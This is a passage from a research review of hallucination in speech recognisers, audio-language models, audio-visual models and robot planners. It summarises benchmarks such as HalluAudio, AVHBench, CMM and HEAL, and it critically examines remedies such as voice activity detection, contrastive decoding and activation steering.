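In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) tested Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 recordings without speech. The model produced words for 40.3% of them. "Thank you" made up about a quarter of this output and "thanks for watching" another tenth. Other phrases credited people with writing subtitles.

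The researchers attribute these phrases largely to Whisper's training on video transcripts. Such lines may well appear on screen while nobody is speaking, which would have taught Whisper to associate them with music or silence. Whisper learned this false expectation from sound paired with text, whereas an adapter VLM inherits priors from its text-only backbone, so multimodal training itself created this confabulation.

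The rate depends heavily on the clips. When Barański and colleagues cut or joined 200 recordings to set lengths, Whisper wrote text for 11.6% of the 10-second versions and 62.3% of the 30-second ones, and the words often changed with the length. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) tested the same version of Whisper on other sounds and with other settings. Whisper wrote words for 61.9% of 42 clips of room noise, 97.0% of music clips and 89.9% of other non-speech sounds. If a lone full stop counts as output, all three figures are 100%. These results are consistent with the 1.4% from the interviews, because almost every interview segment contained speech that Whisper could transcribe.

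### Teaching a recogniser to write nothing

One effective remedy works outside the model. A voice activity detector finds the parts of a recording that contain speech, and Whisper receives only those. Barański and colleagues judged the results by word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words spoken

Added words can push the word error rate above 100%. On speech with noises inserted before or after it, Whisper's rate was 104.8%. A good detector lowered it to 8.0%, and a filter that also deleted repeated text and known stock phrases lowered it to 6.5%. The filter can delete real speech, though, because people do sometimes say "thanks for watching".

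Changing the model can also reduce invented speech. *AURA* (2026) reports that Whisper large-v3 wrote words for 89.2% of clips of urban sounds. Fine-tuning three attention heads in the decoder, following the approach of *Calm-Whisper* (2025), reduced this to 2.1%, while the word error rate on clean English speech rose only from 1.91% to 2.10%. A different method reduced the share of clips to below 1% after long training, but errors on clean speech rose to 15.2%.

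Clean English speech is an easy test, though. Zolkepli also measured how often a recogniser transcribes the stock phrases when they are in the recording, using synthetic speech in 83 languages. Large-v3 transcribed 69.8% of the phrases. A Malaysian version of Whisper, trained partly on non-speech audio, wrote words for only 9.3% of the non-speech sounds but transcribed just 41.1% of the phrases. Zolkepli infers that it had learned to avoid writing rather than to detect silence. That is only part of the explanation for the missed phrases, because this version had also lost most of its ability in other languages.

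Zolkepli's paired training runs give better evidence. Zolkepli trained one model in each of 33 pairs on non-speech clips and ordinary speech, and the other on the same data plus 22,845 clips of a voice speaking the stock phrases. Adding these clips improved phrase recovery in 32 pairs and reduced invented words in 31. The model that Zolkepli rates best wrote words for 2.4% of the room-noise clips and recovered 82.7% of the phrases, but it comes from one of the two pairs in which invented words did not decrease. It wrote words for 47.8% of real recordings without voices, compared with 15.0% for its partner, though the partner recovered only 51.1% of the phrases. The original large-v3 wrote words for 99.9% of these recordings, but Zolkepli had collected them largely by looking for clips on which large-v3 failed.

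The encoder appears to hold information that the decoder does not use well. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) found signs in the encoder's internal vectors that the model was about to invent text, most clearly in the deeper layers. Steering those vectors reduced large-v3's hallucination rate on non-speech clips from 86.9% to 27.3%, with little harm to its transcripts of speech. In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied two other recognisers. Skipping the encoder's last block changed nearly every transcript, while skipping a middle block had little effect. They describe a working final stage as a precondition for grounded transcripts, but do not claim to have found the full cause of errors that occur naturally.

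### Questions about recordings

Large audio-language models answer questions about sound, as VLMs do about images. *HalluAudio* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 of them, though not every model on every kind of audio. Its 5,720 questions cover, for example, whether two voices overlap, how often a speaker says a word, which of two sounds is louder and what genre a piece of music is. In 621 of the questions, the recording does not support the premise or contain the thing asked about.

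MiMo-Audio had the best average scores for speech (52.8%) and music (75.8%), and Qwen2.5-Omni had the best for everyday sounds (84.7%). On speech, GPT-4o-Audio averaged 45.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 16.6%. These scores are a poor guide to how often the models invent things, because many of the questions test fine listening skills. Gemini also lost many points by refusing to answer, sometimes claiming that it had no access to the audio. This is the reverse of a mirage, since the model denies an input it received. Some of the music tasks may also be flawed. Several models scored exactly 100% on over 250 questions about loudness, which suggests that the same answer may be right every time.

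Two of the tasks on everyday sounds are more informative when read together. One asks about a sound from the clip's labels, and the other about a randomly chosen sound that is absent. These are the results for six models, in per cent correct:

| Model | Labelled sound | Random absent sound |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 93.6 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 97.6 | 11.4 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 95.4 | 39.8 |
| Step-Audio-2 | 99.2 | 62.7 |
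| MiMo-Audio | 71.5 | 95.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 88.0 | 98.2 |

Kimi-Audio and Qwen2-Audio answered "yes" to almost every question. Qwen2.5-Omni could mostly distinguish sounds that were in the recording from sounds that were not, so audio models do not inevitably fail this way.

In another task, Zhao and colleagues asked "What does the speaker say in the recording?" about clips with no intelligible speech. In their published example, six of the 11 models made up fluent speech. Qwen2-Audio gave the sentence "Kids are talking by the door", GPT-4o-Audio began a passage about a crisis in higher education, and MiMo-Audio output "Thank you for watching!", which Whisper might also have produced.

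Ten of the 11 models scored below 10% on this task, but a low score does not necessarily mean that a model invented speech. Step-Audio-2 correctly reported white noise in the example, yet it scored 1.6% on the task. Llama-Omni2 scored 99.9%, and in the example it answered that it had no access to the recording. The automatic grading may have rewarded refusals and rejected accurate descriptions. The question also implies that there is a speaker, which encourages the error just as asking about the logo on a missing cap does.

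### Plausible and implausible sounds

A model might invent a sound because it expects it in that scene, or because it is not using the recording at all. Seth, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Hallucination Attacks*, designed a test to separate these causes. For each clip, Gemini 3 Pro read people's captions and proposed two absent sounds that would suit the scene, such as a dog barking outdoors, and two that would not, such as beeping in a nature recording. The questions either asked directly whether the sound was present or assumed that it was, for example by asking how many times a cow moos. These are the shares of answers that accepted the absent sound, in per cent:

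| Model | Implausible, asked directly | Plausible, asked directly | Implausible, assumed present | Plausible, assumed present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-AQA | 71.7 | 80.1 | 80.0 | 77.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 23.6 | 28.3 | 68.7 | 79.2 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 22.6 | 21.4 | 76.3 | 86.0 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 1.9 | 15.6 | 87.1 | 89.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.9 | 22.0 | 59.7 | 71.1 |
| GPT-4 Audio | 24.4 | 64.3 | 84.4 | 90.7 |

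When asked directly, the models accepted an average of 25.8% of the implausible sounds and 38.6% of the plausible ones. The difference is consistent with reliance on priors. It also suggests that most of the models used the recording to some extent, since they could hardly tell which sounds suited a scene without hearing it. R1-AQA accepted most sounds of both kinds and comes closest to ignoring the audio.

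When the question assumed the sound, the averages rose to 76.0% and 82.3%, so the wording had a far larger effect than the plausibility of the sound. Audio Flamingo 3 rejected 98% of the implausible sounds when asked directly, but accepted 87% of them when the question took them for granted. It could use the recording to reject a sound, but usually did not when the question assumed the sound was there. Seth and colleagues interpret errors on implausible sounds as a basic failure to ground answers in the audio, which is too simple an explanation for this model.

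False cues in the recording can make the problem worse. The researchers put a synthetic voice before some clips, saying, for instance, that it had definitely heard a dog barking. With this cue, all six models more often accepted a question's assumption that a plausible sound was present, and the rate for Gemini 3 Pro rose from 71.1% to 79.7%. This failure is less clear-cut, because a listener might reasonably take the remark as testimony.

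Asking Qwen2.5-Omni to think step by step reduced its acceptance of implausible sounds from 23.6% to 13.6% on direct questions but raised it from 68.7% to 82.9% when the question assumed the sound. Reasoning about pictures similarly increased acceptance of false assumptions. Preference training on 120,000 examples worked better. It roughly halved acceptance of plausible sounds, to 40.2%, when the question assumed them, but acceptance rose from 28.3% to 33.2% on direct questions. Seth and colleagues included real sounds in the training so that the model would not learn to deny every sound, but they report no score for recognising real sounds in their comparison of remedies.

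Some of the accepted sounds may also have been present in the recordings. Seth and colleagues discarded clips with conflicting captions, but captions can omit faint background sounds, which are more likely to suit the scene. Sounds are also more ambiguous than most objects in photographs because they overlap and mask each other, and different sources can sound alike, as rain and frying food do. Part of the gap between plausible and implausible sounds could therefore come from incomplete labels or from mistaking one real sound for another.

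### Attention and meaning

Seth and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Omni attended less to the recording when a question assumed a sound was present than when the model was asked directly whether it was. In *From Attention to Semantics*, Sun, Lv and colleagues (2026) instead compared real and invented sounds within a model's own descriptions. They had Audio Flamingo 3 describe 495 clips and measured its attention to the recording as it named each sound. In the middle layers, the model attended to the recording about as much for invented sounds as for real ones, but the attention could fall on different moments.

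They interpreted those moments with LatentLens, which finds the text whose internal vectors most resemble a given vector. Krojer and colleagues had applied the same method to image patches. The matching texts supported the model's answer when it mentioned flowing water that was in the clip, but they matched something else when it mentioned a bleating goat that wasn't. If the encoder had mistaken some noise for a goat, the texts should have been about goats, so the error probably arose later, in the language model.

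Sun and colleagues then silenced the moments that the model had attended to for the goat and asked for a new description. The goat disappeared, but so did the water. In a larger test, they silenced different parts of 500 clips per model and measured the share of named sounds that were invented, in per cent:

| Parts silenced | Audio Flamingo 3 | Qwen2.5-Omni | Step-Audio 2 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
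| None | 22.7 | 30.5 | 19.7 |
| Random moments | 26.7 | 38.7 | 35.2 |
| Moments attended to for sounds judged real | 30.1 | 43.0 | 40.5 |
| Moments attended to for sounds judged invented | 16.8 | 23.4 | 19.4 |
| The same, sparing moments that support real sounds | 14.9 | 21.4 | 19.4 |

In the random control, silencing arbitrary moments made the descriptions worse, so the improvement in the first two models depends on which moments the researchers silenced. This supports the limited claim that the audio at those moments helps trigger the invented sound, much as ski poles in a picture can lead a model to mention a ski. For Step-Audio 2 mini, silencing the targeted moments was hardly better than leaving the clip unchanged.

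The experiment does not show that the mismatch in meaning causes the invention, because silencing part of a clip removes both the sound and everything the model might have inferred from it. A direct test would leave the recording intact, change the meaning of the internal vectors, and check whether the goat appears or disappears.

The mismatch may still be useful as a warning sign. Sun and colleagues' detector, which flags sounds that lack support from the matching texts, identified invented sounds better than methods based on attention or uncertainty. But according to an appendix, the researchers selected the test clips after inspecting outcomes, so the detector's scores are probably too favourable. The share of sounds judged to be invented also depends on which more general or more specific labels count as a match. For one fixed set of Audio Flamingo 3's descriptions, it ranged from 14.9%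 to 36.0%.

### Comparing the recording with silence

Audio-aware decoding applies contrastive decoding to sound by contrasting a model's predictions for a recording with its predictions for a silent clip of the same length. Hsu, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Object Hallucination in Large Audio-Language Models via Audio-Aware Decoding*, tested it on Qwen2-Audio and two versions of SALMONN. They calculated F1 with "no" as the positive class, so the score rewards a model for rejecting absent sounds. With the contrast strength set to 0.5, F1 rose by between 0.046 and 0.428, depending on the model and the set of questions. These gains include the effect of an added instruction to focus on the audio. Accuracy on a general set of yes/no questions about recordings rose by 5.4 to 10.3 percentage points.

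The benefit was clearest when the absent sounds were random. With the instruction alone, Qwen2-Audio was right 59.4% of the time and answered "yes" to 82.6% of the questions, though only half were about sounds in the recording. With a strength of 1, accuracy rose to 76.2%. If every answer was "yes" or "no", these figures imply that the share of "yes" answers fell from about 73% to 33% for absent sounds, but only from 92% to 86% for sounds that were present.

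When the absent sounds were ones that often accompany those in the clip, F1 rose from 0.281 to 0.435, but accuracy fell slightly, from 46.9% to 46.0%. By the same reasoning, the model rejected about 42% of the absent sounds, up from 21%, but also denied 50% of the real ones, up from 27%. It said "no" more often but was no better at telling real sounds from plausible absent ones, and random guessing would have scored higher on both F1 and accuracy.

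Silence is also a poor substitute for missing evidence. A model that processes audio accurately should confidently answer "no" when asked whether a silent clip contains a barking dog. Subtracting that answer would make "no" less likely for the real recording, even when there is no dog in it. The method seems to help these models because they tend to answer "yes" even when the clip is silent, so it could become less useful, or even harmful, as models get better at recognising silence.

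## Video with sound: when one sense overrides the other

A model given a video of a silent dog may report barking. This is a cross-modal hallucination, a false report about one sense prompted by input from another. Sound can also cause false reports about images, as when a model says lightning is visible because the soundtrack contains thunder. A model that takes in only sound can invent a bark too, but not because of a picture. Since cross-modal hallucination requires at least two senses, it is one of the clearest candidates for a form of confabulation that multimodal training adds.

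### A test in both directions

*AVHBench* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2024) was the first test designed for this error. Nearly half of its 2,136 videos have the soundtrack of a different video. Some questions are about whether something audible is also visible, and others are about whether something visible is making a sound. The right answer is "yes" for exactly half of the questions of each type. A model that assumed visible things make sounds would answer "yes" to every question of the second type and score 50% on them.

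The researchers tested six models with both senses, then removed the sense that the question did not ask about. These are the results, in per cent correct:

| Model | Is it visible? Both senses | Video only | Is it making a sound? Both senses | Sound only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PandaGPT | 58.5 | 65.0 | 61.3 | 64.1 |
| OneLLM | 53.7 | 76.5 | 44.3 | 59.6 |
| ChatBridge | 52.9 | 56.5 | 32.8 | 52.6 |
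| ImageBind-LLM | 50.3 | 52.6 | 50.0 | 50.8 |
| Video-LLaMA | 50.1 | 50.0 | 50.2 | 58.4 |
| X-InstructBLIP | 18.1 | 46.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 |

When given both video and sound, most models scored about as well as guessing or worse, and Video-LLaMA answered "yes" to almost everything. Removing the other sense raised accuracy in 11 of the 12 comparisons, but several models still scored close to 50%, so they could barely do the task even with one sense. According to Kim and colleagues, PandaGPT and Video-LLaMA had never trained on audio, and OneLLM had not trained on the senses jointly. For these three, the results show how a model performs when it receives both senses without having learned to combine them.

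Training on both senses removed most of the problem in Video-LLaMA. The researchers improved its audio connector and fine-tuned the model on 87,624 questions, produced in much the same way as the test. Its accuracy rose to 83.9% on questions about what was visible and 77.3% on questions about what was making a sound. When given only the relevant sense, the trained model scored 85.2% and 81.1%, so adding the other sense still lowered its accuracy by 1.3 and 3.8 points.

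### Over-reliance and false associations

Leng, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *The Curse of Multi-Modalities*, sorted such errors by their suspected cause. Their test, CMM, has six groups of 200 clips, with one question per clip about something present and one about something absent. It reports two scores:

perception accuracy = correct "yes" answers / questions about present things

hallucination resistance = correct "no" answers / questions about absent things

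Three of the groups test over-reliance on sight, sound or language. In one clip, a hammer is in view but nobody is using it, and the question is whether hammering can be heard. In another, thunder is audible but no lightning is visible. The language group uses scenes that contradict common knowledge. For example, one video shows fingers wearing tiny shoes on a skateboard, and the question is about shoes worn on feet.

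The other three groups test for false associations, which models learn because two things often occur together in training data. A model may report a phone because a person is in view, barking because a dog is whimpering, or trees because birds are singing.

Leng and colleagues tested the over-reliance explanation by degrading one clip of each type. Blurring the video with the hammer made a false report of hammering less likely, and adding noise to the thunder made a false report of lightning less likely. Blurring the video of the shoes made a false report more likely, because it weakened the only evidence against the language prior. These results match what the explanation predicts, but each comes from a single clip.

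The six groups are not fully distinct. A model that reports hammering when it sees a hammer may do so because the two often occur together in its training data, which would make the error a false association as well. The groups are therefore better for describing the questions than for separating the causes of errors.

In 2024, pictures misled models more than sounds did. Gemini 1.5 Pro rejected only 34% of the absent sounds that a picture suggested, compared with 82% of the absent objects that a sound suggested. *Relevant Evidence Decoding for Audio-Visual Hallucination Mitigation* (Ra, Jung and colleagues, October 2026) and *Mitigating Cross-Modal Hallucinations by Correcting Modality Misrouting in Omnimodal LLMs* (Mi, Pan and colleagues, October 2026) give newer scores. The table shows overall accuracy in per cent, where guessing gives 50. The MiniCPM-o scores are from Mi and colleagues,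 and the other recent scores are from Ra and colleagues.

| Model | Sight misleads | Sound misleads | Language misleads | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | 58.3 | 86.3 | 70.0 | 72.7 |
| VideoLLaMA2.1-7B | 73.5 | 84.0 | 72.5 | 82.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 69.2 | 84.2 | 76.5 | 83.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 69.5 | 71.5 | 82.2 | 82.2 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 78.3 | 67.8 | – | – |

Small open models now do better overall than Gemini 1.5 Pro did, but they still make many errors when one sense misleads. Sight does not always dominate. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B did about equally badly whether sight or sound was misleading, and sound misled MiniCPM-o more than sight did.

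These are not the strongest models of 2026. *C³PO* (2026), a newer test that includes deliberate conflicts between the senses, reports a large gap between people and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and says that the performance of smaller open models often collapses when the senses conflict. It also describes models as relying too much on text and sound and too little on sight, the reverse of the 2024 finding.

### When an added sense hurts

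*AVI-Bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest comparison of models with and without the second sense. It tested 27 models on 250 questions about what was visible, with and without the sound, and on 250 questions about what was audible, with and without the video. The paper reports that removing the other sense improved most models, but its published scores are more evenly divided. Removing the sound helped 14 models, and removing the video helped 13.

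Some of these comparisons are misleading. Without the video, GPT-4o answered 27.2% of the questions about sound correctly and GPT-4o mini 8.0%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. They may have declined to answer because the video was missing. Among models that scored at least 50% in both conditions, removing the second sense helped 10 of 19 with questions about sight and 10 of 16 with questions about sound.

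The effect varied widely between models, as these results show (in per cent correct):

| Model | Visible? Video only | Both senses | Audible? Sound only | Both senses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-Omni | 79.2 | 74.0 | 72.4 | 54.4 |
| Video-LLaMA2 | 32.4 | 44.8 | 86.8 | 70.0 |
| Human-Omni 7B | 86.4 | 86.0 | 71.6 | 57.2 |
| Video-SALMONN | 75.2 | 57.6 | 61.6 | 58.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0 | 79.2 | 77.2 | 70.8 |
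| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.0 | 86.4 | 79.2 | 80.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 79.4 | 82.4 | 75.8 | 77.6 |

The first three models scored 14 to 18 points lower on questions about sound when the picture was added, a drop too large to be chance. With only 250 questions, the small gains for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-Omni could be noise.

A larger experiment suggests that Qwen2.5-Omni is vulnerable too. Ra and colleagues had the 7B version decide from the question alone whether it needed audio, video or both, then gave it only that input. Accuracy rose from 76.2% to 81.7% on AVHBench and from 82.2% to 88.3% on CMM. These tests have thousands of questions, so the gains are better evidence than the small difference in AVI-Bench.

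More input from the sense a question isn't about can also do more harm. In *Don't Let the Video Speak*, Baid, Xue and Grauman (2026) gave Video-LLaMA2 a growing number of video frames while asking about sounds, and its accuracy fell from 76.8% to 74.0%. When the questions were about what was visible, adding sound to the videos raised accuracy from 61.5% to 77.2%. The researchers take this as a sign that misleading sounds do little harm, but the gain may instead come from the model doing badly when a video has no soundtrack.

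### Swapping pictures and soundtracks

Removing a sense changes the kind of input a model receives. Ma and Lin (2026), in *Seeing What Should Be Heard*, avoided this by swapping real pictures and soundtracks between clips. Suppose the question is whether a cello can be heard, and one clip has a cello and the other a trumpet. Combining the two pictures with the two soundtracks gives four cases. In each, let m(picture, sound) be the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". With c for cello and t for trumpet,

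sound effect = ½ [m(c,c) − m(c,t) + m(t,c) − m(t,t)]

picture effect = ½ [m(c,c) − m(t,c) + m(c,t) − m(t,t)]

picture's share = |picture effect| / (|sound effect| + |picture effect|)

As an invented example, suppose m(c,c) is 4, m(c,t) is 1, m(t,c) is −1 and m(t,t) is −4. The sound effect is 3 and the picture effect is 5, so the picture's share is 5/8. The model answers correctly on both original clips, but it reports a cello when the picture shows a cello and the sound is a trumpet, because m(c,t) is positive. If a model answered only from the sound, the picture's share would be zero.

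In models based on Qwen2.5-Omni and in MiniCPM-o-2.6, the share was close to one half, so the picture affected answers about sound roughly as much as the sound did. Further training did not remove this effect, and some reinforcement learning that used another model as a judge increased it.

### First-person video

Body-worn cameras produce unsteady video in which hands and objects often block the view, so sound can be especially useful. In *Exploring Audio Hallucination in Egocentric Video Understanding*, Seth, Mei and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 questions about the sounds in 300 first-person clips. They distinguished foreground sounds, which the wearer's actions cause, from background sounds such as wind or music.

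| Model | Real foreground sound | Real background sound | Absent foreground sound | Absent background sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 56.2 | 63.4 | 27.3 | 39.5 |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 35.2 | 52.6 | 20.7 | 30.4 |
| MiniCPM | 39.4 | 41.7 | 19.3 | 29.6 |
| ImageBind-LLM | 28.5 | 44.5 | 21.2 | 20.5 |

The scores are percentages of correct answers. When a sound was absent, the correct answer was that it could not be heard. When asked where the music was coming from in a clip with no music, VideoLLaMA2 named the person's handbag, and Qwen2.5-Omni suggested a speaker or a phone.

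The question's wording explains part of this failure, since "Where is the music coming from?" assumes that there is music. In tests with sound alone, such assumptions had a much larger effect than the plausibility of the sound. Seth and colleagues do not report scores with the video removed, so the table doesn't show how many errors came from the picture. One of their examples suggests that some did, because VideoLLaMA2's output described the sound of digging when the video showed digging tools, with or without the audio.

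The labels are another weakness. The researchers started from descriptions of the audio by Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that invents sounds and was one of those they tested. People removed redundant and badly written questions, but the paper does not describe checking every label against the recording.

### Invented events and wrong order

Video models can also invent events when there is no misleading sound. CMM's language group tests this by showing models videos of unlikely events, such as fish flying through the air, and asking whether the usual event took place. In 2024, GPT-4o correctly answered no 77% of the time, and CogVLM2-Video only 5%. The whole group also covers objects, and accuracy on it ranged from 72.5% to 82.2% in the 2026 results.

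Models with larger language backbones made fewer of these errors. LLaVA-OneVision rejected 55.0% of the usual objects and events with a backbone of half a billion parameters, and 75.5% with one of 72 billion. Most model families show the same trend on altered pictures of animals and objects.

These models make more errors about timing than about content. Ra and colleagues also used SVHalluc, which tests whether models match speech to what a video shows. The three models they tested scored 63.0% to 76.1% on questions about meaning but only 39.5% to 44.9% on questions about timing. The videos include speech, so these scores do not isolate errors in vision. On Daily-Omni, a general test of video with sound, Mi and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and MiniCPM-o-2.6 each answered 55.6% of questions about the order of events correctly, compared with about 75% of those that required inference.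 Wrong answers about order misstate what happened, though they may be guesses rather than confident inventions.

### Remedies and their cost

Baid and colleagues used preference training to make models rely more on sound. Some of their training videos have the soundtrack of another clip. For questions about the sound, the model learns to prefer a description of the actual soundtrack to one of the picture. It also learns to give a caption a lower probability when the sounds mentioned in the caption have been removed. In Video-LLaMA2, this training changed only the layer that connects the audio encoder to the backbone.

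On AVHBench's questions about sound, the training raised accuracy from 74.0% to 79.9%. The published precision and recall imply that the model correctly identified 77.0% of the silent objects as silent, up from 59.5%, but recognised 82.8% of the real sounds, down from 88.5%. The real sounds come from visible objects, so accuracy rose by 17.5 points when sight and sound conflicted and fell by 5.7 points when they agreed. The training therefore improves overall accuracy on such questions only if more than about a quarter of them involve a conflict.

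The drawback was smaller on CMM. When sight was misleading, the model correctly rejected 82.0% of absent sounds, up from 64.5%, and recognized 80.5% of real ones, down from 82.0%. When picture and soundtrack matched, its descriptions of sounds also improved, but its descriptions of the pictures got slightly worse on both measures.

Mi and colleagues correct the model while it answers. They call the underlying problem modality misrouting, meaning that the model has the right evidence but the other sense keeps it from affecting the answer. Their method, CaRe, first asks the model which sense the question requires and runs it with that sense alone. If the two answers disagree, CaRe shifts the model's internal vector in its last three layers:

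new vector = vector with both senses + α × (vector with one sense − vector with both senses)

The strength α is larger when the model is more confident with one sense. On the CMM groups where sight or sound misleads, this raised accuracy from 70.5% to 85.9% for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and from 73.0% to 86.9% for MiniCPM-o-2.6.

The reported gains on AVHBench are less reliable. When MiniCPM-o's original and single-sense answers to yes/no questions about sounds conflicted, the single-sense answer was right 48.6% of the time, so the original answer must have been right 51.4% of the time. CaRe was right on 59.4% of these questions, 8 points more than the original answers. That improvement on only some of the questions cannot raise accuracy on all of them by the reported 8.9 points, so the two results probably come from different set-ups.

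CaRe did not reduce overall accuracy on ordinary videos. On Daily-Omni, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B rose from 61.5% to 61.8% and MiniCPM-o from 61.0% to 61.5%, although Qwen lost 1.5 points on comparison questions. CaRe needs extra runs of the model and a fixed list of possible answers, so it cannot yet correct free-form descriptions.

Ra and colleagues use a form of contrastive decoding that strengthens only the evidence from the sense the question asks about. Averaged over their tests, it raised the share of correct "yes" answers from 78.8% to 84.7% and lowered the share of false "yes" answers from 23.6% to 19.3%. A model can therefore be misled less often without missing more of what is there.

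### When the picture is a good guide

Inferring a sound from a picture is often reasonable. A police car with flashing lights may well have its siren on, and the picture can help when the recording is noisy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the picture makes a siren four times as likely as no siren. If the recording is clear and would be a hundred times more likely without a siren than with one, the odds of a siren fall to 1 to 25, and the model should say that it hears none. If the recording is noisy and would be only twice as likely without a siren, the odds are still 2 to 1 in favour of one. The model could then say that there is probably a siren, as long as it makes clear that this is an inference.

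A model errs when it gives the picture too much weight or reports an inference from it as something heard. A deaf viewer who relies on the model's captions couldn't tell whether a sound was heard or inferred. Ma and Lin point out that ordinary training does little to discourage these errors, because the picture and sound in a real clip usually support the same answer. A model earns the same reward whether it identifies an instrument by sight or by ear.

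The tests also contain far more conflicts than ordinary video does, so their error rates overstate how often the habit causes mistakes in everyday use. Still, two studies weakened the habit without reducing accuracy on ordinary questions, which is evidence against its being mostly helpful. Ra and colleagues' method raised Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's accuracy from 64.5% to 67.1% on MUSIC-AVQA, a general set of questions about musical performances. Ma and Lin trained a model on all four combinations of picture and sound, taking the right answer from whichever sense the question asked about. This reduced the picture's share of the effect on answers about sound by 59.9%, and they report no loss of accuracy on ordinary questions about sound.

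## Robots and embodied agents asked for things that are not there

Robots use multimodal models in two main ways. Given an instruction and a description or photograph of the scene, a planner writes a list of goals, which other software turns into movements. A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements of the robot's arm. Developers usually make a VLA by further training a vision-language model on recordings of robots that people operated by remote control.

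A planner can confabulate in the ordinary sense, because a goal such as "turn on the washing machine" implies that there is a washing machine. A VLA makes no statements, so the closest equivalent is a movement that would make sense only if something false were true, such as closing the gripper on an empty spot. Such a movement is weaker evidence of confabulation than a false sentence, because the robot may have been reaching for a real object and missed.

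### Plans that name missing objects

Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *HEAL*, tested 12 language models as planners for simulated household robots. Each model received an instruction and a list of the objects in the scene, along with the states each object could be in. It then had to write goals for the state of an object ("washing machine: on") or for the relation between two objects ("soap inside washing machine"). For a scene x and a plan y, the researchers define hallucination as

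H(x, y) = 1 if y names an object that is not in the scene or a state that is not allowed, and 0 otherwise

One model, for example, gave a chair the state "arranged", although the only options were clean, free, grabbed and occupied.

The researchers made the instruction and the scene conflict in four ways. They mentioned an extra object in the instruction that was not in the scene, removed a needed object from the scene, replaced the names of objects in the scene with synonyms, or swapped in an unrelated scene that had nothing the task required. They then measured how many of the missing objects, or of the replaced names, appeared in the plans. These are the results for seven models in VirtualHome, the harder of two simulators, in per cent:

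| Model | Extra object mentioned | Needed object removed | Objects renamed | Unrelated scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 60.5 | 36.6 | 27.4 | 66.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 81.0 | 46.6 | 28.3 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.0 | 46.7 | 21.8 | 60.1 |
| GPT-4o | 3.5 | 31.1 | 27.0 | 60.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.2 | 45.5 | 36.6 | 40.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.2 | 50.9 | 7.8 | 61.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0 | 8.3 | 7.2 | 20.1 |

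The conflicts caused most of these errors. With unaltered prompts, 1.0% of the objects in GPT-4o's plans were missing from the scene, compared with 36.8% when the scene was unrelated to the task. Rates were much lower in the other simulator, BEHAVIOR, where the instructions closely match the goals and leave little for the model to fill in.

The test counts some harmless outputs as hallucinations. One instruction asked the robot to put books on a shelf without bumping into the printer, but there was no printer. A model that wrote the goal "do not touch the printer" was marked the same as one that planned to use it. In the renaming test, a model could fail by writing "bucket" when the scene listed a "pail". The tests with a removed object or an unrelated scene are better evidence, because the plan then depends on something that does not exist.

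Plans that named no missing objects were not always sensible either. When the scene was unrelated to the task, the right response was to refuse or write an empty plan. Among the plans that named no missing object, 66% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's were refusals or empty, compared with only 19% of Llama 3.3 70B's. Many of the others misused available objects. For example, a model asked to turn on a washing machine in a bathroom without one turned on the shower.

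In this test, the models received the scenes as text, so they did not have to recognise anything. Several of them, including Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.3 70B, are text-only. This failure can therefore occur without faulty perception or multimodal training. The models accept a false assumption in the request, as they do when an image is missing.

Chakraborty and colleagues also ran a small test with pictures, using only the extra-object conflict and three VLMs. The models named between 31.8% and 46.9% of the absent objects when they had only an image of the scene, between 30.3% and 41.5% when they had only an accurate text list, and between 24.1% and 36.4% when they had both. Pictures alone were slightly worse than the list alone, but adding them to the list helped all three models. This is modest evidence that a second source of information can reduce confabulation.

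### Planning from photographs

*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on real photographs from five robotics datasets. In 1,250 cases, the instruction named an object that was not in the picture, such as a rubber duck. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to act or asked for clarification in 75.2% of these cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 59.4%, Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 in 31.7% and GPT-5.4 in 10.4%. Gemini Robotics ER is made for robots, so specialised training had not solved the problem.

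Some failures to decline are not confabulations. If a plan was to search the desk for a missing note and then pick it up, the grading model counted it as acting rather than declining, but the note might have been just out of view. Across the test's eight kinds of faulty instruction, GPT-5.4 failed to decline 5,289 times. An automatic analysis classified 287 of these failures as proposing a search, 430 as inventing a target, such as a red card beside a box, and 702 as treating an uncertain object as if the picture had confirmed it.

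A single photograph cannot establish that an object is missing from a room, so *VLN-NF* (2026), a navigation test, requires the agent to explore the area named in the instruction before reporting that the object is not there.

The prompt strongly affected how often models declined faulty instructions. Yeke and colleagues' standard prompt told models to say what they would do to complete the task, and did not mention declining. When the researchers told models that they could decline and listed when to do so, the refusal rate across all kinds of faulty instruction rose from 18.2% to 90.8% for Gemini Robotics ER and from 15.4% to 88.3% for GPT-5.4 Mini. But every instruction in the test was faulty, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%. The results therefore don't show whether the models can tell a faulty instruction from a good one.

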